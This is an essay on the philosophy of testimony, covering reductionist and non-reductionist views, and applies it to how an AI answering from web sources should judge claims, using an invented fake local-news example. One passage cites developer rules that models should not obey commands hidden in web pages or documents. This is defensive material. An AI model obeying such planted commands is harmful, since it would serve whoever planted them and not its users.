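# How an AI Should Decide Which Sources to Believe, and How Its Users Should Decide Whether to Believe It

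## What an AI intermediary does, and what it means to believe a source

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything a person says or writes as true, which others believe, if they believe it, because someone said so. This includes a neighbour's remark about the roads, a train timetable and an encyclopedia entry. Courts use the word more narrowly, for what a witness declares under oath. Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony in the broader sense. Nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of others, from scientists to journalists, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes.

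An AI intermediary is a system that answers a user's question by building an answer from claims in web pages, documents and other sources. It needs a way to decide which claims to believe, and its users need a way to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers have argued over the human versions of both problems since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century.

### Testimony, justification and defeaters

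The hearer receives a claim and must decide whether to believe it. The source makes the claim, and can be a person, a publication, an institution, a database or another AI. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) gives the example of one person who looks out of the window and sees that it snowed in the night, and a second who learns of the snow only by being told. The second person must get from "she says it snowed" to "it snowed". Faulkner separates two questions: what justifies the hearer in accepting the report, and what makes the resulting belief knowledge. The first question matters more here.

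Justification is, roughly, whatever ties a belief to the truth, such as evidence, good reasons, or a dependable way of forming beliefs. A justified belief can still be false, as when someone carefully reads a normally accurate timetable and gets the wrong departure time because the timetable is mistaken. A lucky guess can also be true without being justified.

Nick Leonard's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) opens with two cases that differ only in what a sports fan knows about the source. In the first, a friend tells the fan that the fan's team won last night. The fan knows the friend is a highly reliable sports reporter and has no reason for doubt, so the belief is clearly justified. In the second, a stranger says the same thing. The fan has no idea whether the stranger usually tells the truth, and no particular reason to think the stranger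 doesn't. Leonard finds it "a lot less clear" whether the fan may believe the stranger.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who sees a blue widget and then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. Similarly, if the fan hears that the stranger left the ground at half-time, the result may well be right, but the stranger's word is a much weaker reason to believe it. Other defeaters are evidence against the claim itself, as when the fan hears that fog stopped the match.

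A defeater still applies to a hearer who fails to notice it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Leonard separates psychological defeaters, doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. A sports fan with years of proof that a friend invents scores has a normative defeater, however much the fan likes the friend. An AI would likewise have a normative defeater for a site's claims if its search results included a page exposing the site as a fake, even if the AI didn't take that page into account.

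Further evidence can defeat a defeater. In a well-known case, a library visitor sees a man who looks like Tom Grabit steal a book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. The visitor then learns that the mother is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin, so the original belief that Tom stole the book is justified again. The defeater was the mother's testimony, so the visitor had to decide whether to believe her before weighing it.

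Philosophers disagree about how much counts as testimony. C. A. J. Coady's influential definition, as Leonard reports it, requires a speaker with the relevant competence or credentials, whose statement is evidence on some unresolved question. On that definition, an unqualified speaker does not testify. Elizabeth Fricker places no restriction on the subject or on the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey separates giving testimony from receiving it. In her account, a speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, and a hearer receives testimony by reasonably taking an act of communication to convey information, whatever the speaker meant. The broad definitions suit AI better because much of the text an AI finds online has no identifiable author or came out of a computer program, and the AI still has to decide whether to believe it.

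Believing a statement also differs from believing the person who makes it. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence. The hearer can decline to rely on that responsibility and treat the speaker's words like a thermometer reading. Faulkner similarly distinguishes two kinds of trust. A skater who trusts the ice to hold is making a prediction and is disappointed if it breaks, whereas a person who trusts a friend to tell the truth can be betrayed. An AI needs only the predictive kind of trust when it uses websites and databases, but it is less obvious that users trust an AI only in that way.

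### The source, the AI and the user

Suppose a user asks an AI whether a candidate for county office voted against a bond to pay for flood defences. The AI searches the web and finds one article reporting that the candidate did, on a site with a name like a local newspaper's. Four other sites repeat the article. The AI finds no official record of the vote.

The case is invented, but sites of this sort are common. In *Sad Milestone* (2024), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 1,265 American "pink slime" outlets in June 2024, more than the number of daily local newspapers in the country. These outlets pose as neutral local news but are backed by or tied to partisan groups or hostile governments. The comparison leaves out weekly papers and broadcasters, and readers do not land on sites at random, so it does not support NewsGuard's conclusion that a site purporting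 to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake. The figure is also more than two years old. In the Center for Health Journalism's *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’*, Philip Napoli of Duke University compares such outlets to "sleeper sites" that wait for a political moment, such as a county election. Researchers who collected the outlets' output for 78 days found that computers had generated 97% of some 217,000 articles. Still, the site in the example could equally be a real paper with two reporters and an old web design, and its name alone does not show which it is.

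In the example, the site is the source and the AI is the intermediary between it and the user. The AI is a hearer of the site, whose claim it must believe, doubt or set aside, and a speaker to the user. The user is a hearer of the AI and may never see the site.

Some philosophers would object to calling an AI a hearer or a speaker. Marchal and colleagues at Google note a continuing dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs or intentions to communicate as humans do. They set it aside because the systems' effects on people matter either way. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) uses "belief" to describe how an AI's responses can be interpreted, without taking a position on its mental states. In this sense, an AI believes the article if its answer treats the claim as true.

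*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that a model trained on text inherits the products of testimony without being a party to it, because the model is neither a normal hearer, who trusts under shared norms, nor a speaker who assumes responsibility. The argument is strongest for what a model absorbs in training. A system that fetches an article to answer a question does receive a particular claim from a particular site, and has to decide what to do with it. The objection has more force when the model is the speaker, because Moran's kind of reason for belief depends on a speaker who answers for what is said.

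Users nevertheless seem to treat AI systems as speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and states of affairs from which we can infer things, as we infer from a wet pavement that it has rained. The paper argues that people in ordinary conversation treat an AI as an informant, and that its first-person language and readiness to correct itself encourage this. The evidence is partly an appeal to readers' own experience, and the paper makes an exception for researchers and others who verify everything as a policy.

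According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from an AI's answer to the underlying news source. That figure is low mainly because only about 9% of people in those places use chatbots for news. The numbers are rounded and self-reported, but they suggest that roughly four in nine users click through regularly. The rest mostly know only what the AI tells them about the source.

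### How claims reach the AI

Claims reach an AI through five channels, and they differ in how much the AI can learn about who made the claim.

The oldest is training text. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, an enormous set of internal numbers, to fit a huge body of writing, and it stores a great deal of information that later questions can draw out. Little of this information comes with provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources, their provenance or the defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that went with their claims. A model might hold that a candidate opposes public borrowing, with no trace of whether this came from a voting record or an opponent's leaflet.

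Retrieved pages are better in this respect because they come with an address, and often a date and a byline, which the AI can investigate.

Tool outputs are the results of programs that the AI runs, such as a calculator or a database query. A web search is also a tool, but the text on a page it returns comes from whoever published the page. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says they may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

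AIs increasingly get information from other AIs. One system may split a task among several subordinate systems and combine what they send back. If one of them has read the county article and returns a two-line summary, the AI that writes the answer is relying on another system's account of what the article reported.

The last channel is the user. Someone who writes "I was at the meeting and she voted no" is a source as well as the audience. Anthropic discusses a user who asks about medication overdoses and claims to be a nurse, which the model cannot verify.

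Developers' published rules for these channels deal mostly with which instructions an AI should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, so a model should not obey a command hidden in a web page. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information. Neither rule settles whether the information is true, so an AI could ignore every command on the look-alike site and still repeat the site's account of the vote.

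### What an AI can check and what it must take on trust

Loi distinguishes verification, where a hearer can inspect a claim directly, from testimony, where the hearer cannot. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader who can follow the steps doesn't need to trust the author. When a hearer can't inspect a claim, the character of the source becomes evidence about whether the claim is true.

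A single document often contains both claims an AI can check for itself and claims it can't. Suppose the county article also puts the cost of the bond at $300 a year for each of 20,000 households, or $6 million in all. The AI can check the multiplication, and it can compare the five sites and establish that four of them carry the same text as the first. But it can't establish the number of households by arithmetic, and it can't observe the vote, so for those claims it has verified only that a site published them.

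Official records are testimony too. An AI that relies on the minutes of a county meeting is taking the word of the clerk who wrote them. The minutes deserve far more credit than an unknown website because the clerk has a duty to record the meeting accurately and other people would notice a mistake.

Loi also counts empirical demonstrations with transparent methods as verification, which seems too generous. A reader of an experimental paper can check whether the conclusion follows from the data, but must trust that the researchers ran the experiment and recorded the data honestly. Loi also claims that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony. This is plausible for questions about news, law, health or politics, though Loi offers no count. The share of testimony must be lower for an AI that writes software and can run the code to see whether it works.

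### The two questions

For claims on the testimony side of the line, one question is when the AI should believe its sources. Under reductionism, it should believe a source only if it has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the source reliable. Under non-reductionism, it may believe what it reads unless it has a defeater. The county article is a hard case for both views because the AI has no positive reason to think the site reliable and has found nothing that contradicts the story. The AI is in the same position as the fan with the stranger, except that its answer may reach many people.

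The other question is how the user should judge the AI, and a good answer to the first question does not settle it. An AI might weigh its sources carefully but give the user no way to tell, or it might have a good record overall and still be wrong about this candidate. OpenAI notes that users typically see their own messages and the assistant's replies, and only in some cases the traffic between the assistant and its tools. Audits can show how AI systems treat sources in general, but the user has to judge one answer about one vote. The AI could write "Yes, the candidate voted against the bond" whether it had found the minutes or only the article and its four copies.

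## The view that trust needs positive reasons

Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons to believe what a source tells them. They are called reductionists because they claim that justification for believing testimony reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes them as treating belief in testimony much like drawing an inference, which places a fairly heavy burden on the hearer. Their opponents compare it to seeing or remembering.

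The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the thesis exactly. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if, and only if, the hearer

- has positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony; and
- has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

A hearer has to meet both conditions. A sports fan who believes a stranger about last night's match fails the first condition, even if the stranger is honest. A fan who believes a friend who is a sports reporter meets the first condition, but fails the second on learning that the friend left the match at half-time.

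This view is demanding because it bans reasons that rest on testimony. Without that ban, a hearer could justify trusting one source by citing another and never explain why anyone should believe the second.

### Hume on why people believe witnesses

The view goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that nothing in the nature of a report ties it to the truth. People learn from experience that reports tend to match the facts, just as they learn that smoke comes with fire. Confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". We would have no confidence in testimony if experience had not taught us that people have reasonably good memories, incline towards the truth, and feel shame when caught lying.

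We also learn from experience when to doubt a report. Hume lists the circumstances that should make us suspicious: the witnesses contradict each other, they are few, their character is in question, they stand to gain from what they say, or they speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. One of his examples is gossip in provincial towns, where two young people of similar rank cannot meet twice without the whole neighbourhood saying they will marry. People enjoy spreading such news and being the first to tell it, so a sensible person ignores it until better evidence arrives.

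The chance that a witness will be caught lying also matters. Hume thinks a report deserves most confidence when the witnesses have a reputation to lose and describe public events in a place where any deception would be exposed. By contrast, the ancient false prophet Alexander began his career in Paphlagonia, a remote region whose people had little means of exposing him. His stories became more exaggerated as they spread, people far away had no better information to check them against, and he eventually won the trust of a Roman emperor.

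*David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* argues that, for Hume, watching reports match the facts teaches us about human nature, and this knowledge of human nature justifies believing people. On this interpretation, it is a mistake to read Hume as saying that the hearer just counts true and false reports and believes accordingly. Hume's example of marriage gossip supports the interpretation, because the sensible person in it knows why people spread rumours of engagements but hasn't compiled figures on them.

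### Global reductionism and its problems

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons have to show. Global reductionists say they have to show that testimony in general is reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a friend says that he has got a puppy, and the hearer reasons as follows:

1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. Most of what people say is true.
3. Therefore, my friend got a puppy.

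The hearer knows the first step through perception, having heard the speaker say it. The evidence for the second comes from remembering that what people said in the past mostly turned out to be right. The hearer then infers the rest from these two steps.

The second step is hard to establish without relying on testimony. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* is the best-known attack on reductionism, argued that the attempt is either circular or endless. Suppose the hearer checks what a neighbour said by asking the postman. That helps only if the postman is reliable, so the hearer asks the grocer about the postman. To check the grocer, the hearer must either go back to the neighbour or the postman, which is circular, or ask a fourth person, who must be checked in turn. Coady raised the same objection to Hume's appeal to "our observation". If "our" refers to humanity at large, each of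 us knows about most of those observations only through other people's reports.

A hearer can break out of the circle by checking reports in person, for example by going to see the puppy. But Coady also objects that almost nobody has the time or resources to check enough of them. Showing that testimony is reliable about history, medicine and biology would mean confirming a great many facts in each field at first hand. If global reductionism were true, people would rarely, if ever, be justified in believing what others tell them.

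A global reductionist might answer that checking a sample is enough. Someone who has checked several hundred reports about shop hours, the weather and what's for dinner, and found nearly all of them accurate, could extend the result to all other reports. But the reports that are easy to check are not a fair sample, because they concern things that people seldom get wrong.

Elizabeth Fricker, an Oxford philosopher who defends a different kind of reductionism, treats this lack of uniformity as an objection in its own right. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) calls testimony a "rag-bag category" with respect to its likely truth. People are usually right about which music they like and much less reliable about politics, and an average across the two would not help anyone decide what to believe about either. Even if a hearer could establish the average, it would not justify belief in a particular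 claim. Fricker argues that falsehoods are common enough that the bare fact that someone asserted a thing is not a sufficient reason to believe it. The generalisation would justify belief only if virtually all assertions were true.

### Local reductionism

Fricker solves this by giving up the generalisation. A hearer only has to decide whether to believe this speaker, about this matter, on this occasion, not whether testimony in general is reliable. Local reductionists therefore ask for positive reasons about the particular case. In the puppy example, the second step becomes "my friend usually tells the truth about things like this".

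This shift is meant to block an argument for the rival view. According to that argument, people often gain knowledge from testimony, but hearers generally cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. Testimony could then give knowledge only if hearers had a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy, so they must have that right. Fricker accepts that people learn from testimony but holds that hearers can often, though not always, find independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy.

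For Fricker, the evidence must establish a fact about the speaker that takes the hearer from "she said it snowed" to "it snowed". Fricker calls this fact trustworthiness and defines it in two parts. The speaker must be sincere in making this statement, and must be competent on the point, which means that if the speaker sincerely asserted it on this occasion, it would be true. If both hold and the speaker has said that it snowed, then it snowed. The bare conditional "if she says it snowed, then it snowed", read as true whenever it did snow, is not enough, because a hearer who has looked out of the window can know that it is true without knowing anything about the speaker.

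The standard applies to single statements, so a habitual liar can make one that meets it. Someone who is wrong about most things is still likely to be right about what they had for breakfast, and a normally careful person may be unreliable about something they are emotionally involved in.

Fricker thinks it is better to judge a speaker's trustworthiness by working out why they are making the claim than by looking at their record. A footnote cites Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the person who had always fed it, until the day that person killed it. The chicken would have been less surprised if it had understood the person's motives. Suppose a friend who has always been reliable claims to have seen flying saucers. The friend's record is a reason to believe the claim, but the hearer also considers whether the friend is joking, has lost touch with reality or has fallen for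 an elaborate trick, and compares these explanations with the possibility that the story is true. Several other reductionists also treat believing testimony as an inference to the best explanation.

Fricker allows hearers to make some assumptions without investigating each speaker, unless there are signs to the contrary. They can assume that the speaker is sincere. They can also assume that the speaker is competent, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name, where they work, what they ate this morning and familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. These assumptions depend on how people actually behave. In a community where people who seemed sincere were often lying, hearers would not be entitled to them.

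Fricker insists that this still differs from default trust, because the hearer must monitor the speaker throughout. Monitoring, which can be unconscious, means that the hearer would notice signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them if there were any. Even if the hearer can say only that "she seemed perfectly normal", that is an adequate defence as long as the hearer really can detect such signs.

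Local reductionism deals well with two of the objections to the global version. The hearer has a manageable task, checking some of what a particular speaker says about a particular kind of subject, and doesn't have to average over different subjects. Its answer to the circularity objection is less complete. Fricker says that hearers can confirm a speaker's reliability without circularity, meaning without relying on that same speaker's testimony. But hearers also rely heavily on their general understanding of people, which comes partly from what others have told them. Fricker accepts this, acknowledging that children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting, and considers it hopeless to try to justify all testimony without relying on any of it. Fricker's defence is coherentist, holding that beliefs within a person's whole view of the world can support one another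 without a foundation free of testimony.

Many of the hearers Fricker counts as justified would therefore fail the first condition as the encyclopedia words it. Her position is the more believable one, because no adult could set aside everything learned from other people before judging a source. But anyone who hoped reductionism would rest testimony entirely on something else will see it as a retreat.

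### Young children, strangers and liars

Three-year-olds learn a lot from their parents, but they have not lived long enough to check whether their parents are reliable. If justification needs positive reasons, small children seem unjustified in believing anything their parents tell them. This objection also applies to global reductionism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fricker with the view that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, while children in the developmental phase may believe what they hear as long as they have no reason not to. *Critical notice: Telling and trusting* (Fricker 1995), a review of Coady's book, offered distinctions intended to take the debate further. A footnote in the 1994 paper suggests two other replies to the objection that the theory is too hard on children. The first is that children learn to lie remarkably early, so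 they may understand sooner than one would think that a speaker can say something false. The second is that people who raise the objection may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. If it doesn't, a child could know that the stove is hot without being able to defend the belief.

The exemption is reasonable, but accepting it means conceding that some testimony justifies belief without positive reasons. It also leaves unclear when the developmental phase ends. An adult beginning organic chemistry can't check the textbook any better than a child can check a parent, but the adult has other evidence. For example, a university chose the book, and thousands of students would have complained about serious mistakes. The exemption therefore need not cover adult beginners.

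Strangers present a different problem. A traveller in a new country asks a stranger where the hotel is, and the stranger says it is three blocks away. Most people think it is reasonable for the traveller to believe this. But the traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger, or about whether people in the area answer such questions honestly, so the positive reasons seem too weak to justify the belief.

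Tim Kenyon replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still use information from the context. An earlier version of the same entry similarly notes that someone asking for directions will probably recognise quickly whether the other person is local. One can add that the traveller chose whom to ask, perhaps passing over a couple with suitcases, and that the stranger has nothing to gain by misdirecting a visitor. Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, went further and rejected both the assumption that hearers largely lack reasons for accepting what they are told and the assumption that the reasons they do have are insufficient.

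These replies are persuasive about directions, but they make the example less useful to everyone. Gelfert, in *Beyond the ‘null setting’*, notes that philosophers have tended to support their positions on testimony with highly stylised examples, and that asking a random stranger for directions is the standard one. The example gives so little detail that readers fill in the rest, and whether the traveller has positive reasons for trust depends on whether they picture a friendly local with a shopping bag or a voice in the dark. If ordinary settings nearly always contain enough contextual evidence, reductionists and their opponents will approve of nearly all the same beliefs. They will still disagree about cases where the context is missing, such as a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, where reductionists think that trusting by default would be gullible.

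The last difficulty is empirical. Fricker holds that few people are expert deceivers, so a speaker's manner very often gives a lie away. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber cite research in social psychology suggesting that people are not very good at recognising false testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if hearers must be good at this to have positive reasons, they have far fewer justified beliefs than anyone supposed. Dan Sperber, and Paul Harris and colleagues, have argued the contrary on empirical grounds, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether the reductionist replies succeed.

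Even if Michaelian and Shieber are right, they mainly undermine Fricker's confidence in tone of voice and manner. Most of Hume's grounds for doubt don't depend on reading a face. A hearer can find out whether witnesses disagree, whether they stand to gain and whether a lie would come to light, just as well with a letter as with a conversation. Hearers can also benefit from general honesty without being able to spot the exceptions. If 95 of every 100 people give honest and accurate directions, a traveller who can't identify the other five will still reach the right place 95% of the time. But the traveller's justification then comes from knowing how people behave when asked for directions, and watching the individual adds very little. Monitoring also does little to catch honest mistakes because, as Fricker acknowledges, a speaker's manner reveals a sincere false belief less readily than a lie.

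### A rule a hearer could follow

Local reductionism, with Hume's list of warning signs added, gives a hearer fairly definite instructions:

1. Decide what kind of claim it is. If people are nearly always right about such things, assume that the source is competent. If they aren't, look for evidence that this source has the ability to know and was in a position to find out.
2. Work out why the source is making the claim. Assume sincerity unless something counts against it, such as an interest in the outcome, a conflicting report or a suspicious manner.
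3. Stay alert for such signs throughout, and change your mind if they appear.
4. Ask for better credentials when a mistake would be costly.
5. If the evidence of competence is missing, do not believe the claim on the source's word. This does not mean believing that it is false.

The fourth instruction comes from Fricker's brief remark that a fuller account would consider how serious an error would be. She does not say how much more evidence a decision requires when an error would be serious.

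A voter reads the article saying that the county candidate voted against the flood bond. Anyone at the meeting could have seen the vote, so the claim isn't hard to get right, but the voter doesn't know whether the site sent anyone. The assumption of sincerity is also doubtful, since partisan groups run sites that look just like this one and would have the most to gain from lying during an election. The voter should therefore look for the minutes of the meeting instead of relying on the article. The minutes are testimony too, so under the encyclopedia's strict wording, the voter could rely on them only with reasons that don't depend on what other people have said about county clerks and how they work. Fricker would let the voter use that knowledge, provided that it doesn't come from the clerk who wrote the minutes.

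## The view that trust is the default, and the views in between

A voter has read an article saying that the county candidate voted against the flood bond, and has found nothing that contradicts it. A local reductionist would tell the voter to check the minutes. A non-reductionist would say the voter may believe the article without first finding evidence that the site is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this thesis Presumptive Right, which holds that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

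Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that a person shouldn't believe a source she has good reason to doubt. They differ because reductionists also require positive reasons to trust the source. Even on the non-reductionist view, a voter reading an article about a candidate would lose the right to believe it on learning that the candidate's opponent pays for the site.

The view sounds most natural in small talk. In an example from *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016), a stranger says that she grew up in Spokane, that Spokane is in Washington State, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. Her listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Most people would believe her, and non-reductionists think they would be right to. Non-reductionists give three main arguments for their view.

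### Reid's argument from human nature

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), compared trust in testimony with trust in the senses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may rely on their senses without first proving them reliable, unless they have a reason for doubt.
2. They may do so because nature disposes them to believe what their senses present, and what their senses present is generally accurate.
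3. Nature also disposes people to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted.
4. So people may rely on testimony without first proving it reliable, unless they have a reason for doubt.

Reid called the disposition to tell the truth the principle of veracity and the disposition to believe others the principle of credulity. Each would be useless without the other. Reid also rejected Hume's view that credulity comes from experience, because it is strongest in small children, who have the least experience, and weakens as they discover that people lie.

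Reid admitted that testimony sometimes misleads, but *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985) explains that he considered all our faculties fallible. A straight stick looks bent in water, yet people still trust their eyesight without first proving it reliable.

The point about children explains how trust begins, but a species could be born gullible and be wrong to trust. The argument therefore depends on people tending to tell the truth, and a reductionist will ask how Reid knows this without observing them. Reid can answer that nobody can prove the senses accurate without using them either. That reply is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because people, unlike light, can have a motive to mislead, as a partisan publisher may have with voters.

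### Coady's argument from language

Coady was using the labels "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" by 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also has a positive argument for trust. He imagines a community of Martians whose reports have no connection with the facts, and argues that this description makes no sense because nobody could tell that the Martians were making reports.

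1. To learn what a report means, a child or a visitor has to connect the words with the circumstances in which people use them.
2. If reports hardly ever matched the facts, there would be no connection to learn.
3. So a community whose reports hardly ever matched the facts could not have a shared language for making reports.
4. Human communities do have such languages.
5. So human reports must match the facts to a considerable extent.

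Suppose a visitor hears the local sentence for "it's raining" equally often in rain, sunshine and snow. Neither the visitor nor a local child could work out that the sentence is about rain. Hume wrote as if experience had taught us that testimony tends to be true, which implies that experience might have taught us the opposite. If Coady is right, that could not have happened, because people can understand one another only if those around them often say true things.

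Coady's argument rules out falsehood on a massive scale, but it gives the voter very little help in judging a single article about a bond. A language could survive if people spoke accurately about rain, food and furniture while most political claims were false, and liars need words to keep their ordinary meanings too. Fricker's objection to averaging over all testimony also applies here.

### Burge's argument from reason

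In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge tries to justify trust in each individual message by defending what he calls the Acceptance Principle. It holds that anyone who understands a claim presented as true is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, explains that an entitlement in Burge's sense is a right to believe something, and that a person can have this right without understanding it or even being aware of it. People rely on memory in this way without any theory of why it works.

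Graham condenses Burge's case to three steps:

1. An intelligible message is a sign, though a fallible one, that its source is rational.
2. A rational source is a sign, though a fallible one, of truth.
3. So an intelligible message is a fallible sign of truth.

The first step relies on the idea that making a meaningful claim takes a system of beliefs and intentions, which wind and waves lack. For the second, Burge argues that a rational being forms beliefs through perception, memory and reasoning, and would not make claims about matters it isn't competent to judge. Burge thinks both steps follow from what reason is, without any observation of how people behave. The argument would therefore apply to a rational Martian as well as a human. A language model is a harder case, though it also produces intelligible sentences.

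One objection is that lying is often rational. Someone selling a car with a bad gearbox may profit by calling it sound. Burge replies that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, and that a liar can be rational overall while still working against that function. A hearer who sees no sign of special interests may presume that reason is functioning normally and that the speaker is sincere.

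Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that Burge has found its basis. Having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector may give more false alarms than correct ones and still keep rabbits alive. Reason could also have the function of reaching the truth in a person's own thinking without having the function of passing it on to other people. Finally, much of what people report comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge had given up the claim that perception must be reliable in normal conditions.

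The rabbit example is a serious problem for Burge. If a source can have the function of presenting the truth and still lie often, a hearer needs to know how often people actually lie, and can learn that only by observation. Graham notes that the Acceptance Principle might still be true because of contingent facts about human social life. But default trust would then depend on how honest people are, much as Fricker's assumption of sincerity does, and the two views would be closer than they seem.

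### The anonymous blogger and the alien notebook

Critics say that default trust permits gullibility. In Fricker's test case, a reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no reason to doubt the claim and none to think the blogger reliable. Presumptive Right seems to allow the reader to believe it, which strikes many philosophers as irresponsible.

Jennifer Lackey devised a purer case, which Perrine quotes and tries to answer in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2014). Sam, an average adult, is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. He knows nothing about this kind of alien or its planet. The book seems to be a diary in English, and its first page reports that tigers ate some of the aliens while they were exploring Earth. Sam believes the report. Lackey adds that it is true and that the alien wrote it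 reliably.

Lackey thinks Sam's belief is plainly irrational. These aliens might normally deceive one another. Their language might look like English but use "not" to affirm things. What looks like a diary might be their science fiction. Sam has no evidence for any of these possibilities, so he appears to have no defeater, but he has no evidence against them either. If he still shouldn't believe the diary, the absence of defeaters is not enough to justify belief.

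Perrine replies that Sam does have a normative defeater, because he ought to be in doubt even if he isn't. Like any adult, Sam knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. Experience with human speakers lets us dismiss far-fetched possibilities, such as a language that only resembles English. Sam can't dismiss them, because he knows he is dealing with a completely new kind of source.

Lackey could object that this concedes reductionism, since Sam's problem seems to be that he lacks evidence of the author's reliability. Perrine answers with two variations on the case. If Sam finds the diary without seeing who dropped it, he will reasonably assume the author is human, and Perrine thinks he can learn from it. If Sam is four years old and knows little about how testimony goes wrong, Perrine thinks he can learn from it even knowing that an alien wrote it. Sam hasn't checked the author's record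 in either version. Perrine thinks the adult Sam's doubt in the original case comes from combining what he knows about testimony with his awareness that this source is new.

Malagutti (2023), in *Perrine's Asymmetry*, objects that this appeal to background information is asymmetric. It does seem uneven to let general knowledge of testimony take away Sam's right to believe when the rest of us don't need that knowledge to have the right. Perrine can reply that a driver needs no knowledge of brakes to be entitled to drive, but loses the entitlement on learning that the brakes may have failed. Still, his account has the odd result that knowing less can entitle a hearer to believe more. A voter who has never heard of fake local news sites is entitled to trust the county article, while a better-informed voter is not.

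Perrine accepts that experience raises the standard. The same is true of perception, since someone who knows about coloured lighting has to be more careful in judging the colour of a widget. But if background knowledge can defeat trust so easily, an experienced adult can seldom rely on the default alone. Perrine notes Burge's own concession that the Acceptance Principle does not often apply.

### Trusting while keeping watch

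Sanford Goldberg, a non-reductionist, discusses the case of Polyanna, who believes everything she hears and never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. She hears a true report and has no reason to doubt it (no defeater), but she would have believed it even if she had known it was absurd. Goldberg agrees with the critics that her belief is unjustified.

Goldberg and David Henderson (2006) therefore add the condition that the hearer must monitor for defeaters, much as Fricker's hearer monitors for signs of untrustworthiness. The hearer doesn't have to investigate the speaker or have proof of reliability before believing. According to Herbert, Goldberg suggests that much of this monitoring is unconscious, carried out by processes that constantly compare what people hear with what they already believe. If a neighbour says that the library is open and the hearer remembers that it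 closed down last year, the conflict prompts conscious thought. The hearer may then reject the report or decide that the memory is out of date.

In related work from psychology and anthropology, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argued that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against being misinformed by others. Some of these may draw on the abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, such as watching for cheats. Epistemic vigilance is a claim about how human minds work, whereas the monitoring condition is a claim about what justification requires. Herbert illustrates the difference by noting that people often grimace when they open a tight jar, but the grimace does not open it. Similarly, hearers might monitor all the time even if justification doesn't require it.

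Vigilance helps non-reductionists answer the complaint that monitoring is too much work. But if justification requires vigilance, the beliefs small children form from testimony may again count as unjustified. In *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, Lackey (2005) argues that if the objection from young children undermines reductionism, a variant of it undermines non-reductionism as well. The monitoring condition illustrates this, since a child too young to judge reliability may also be too young to recognise a reason for doubt.

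### Whether monitoring brings positive reasons back

Fricker argued that only reductionists can give monitoring an important role, but Goldberg and Henderson rejected this conclusion. When a working smoke alarm is silent, that is evidence that there is no fire. Similarly, if a hearer would notice signs of dishonesty and notices none, that is some evidence that the speaker is honest. A hearer who monitors well therefore seems to have a positive reason to believe the speaker.

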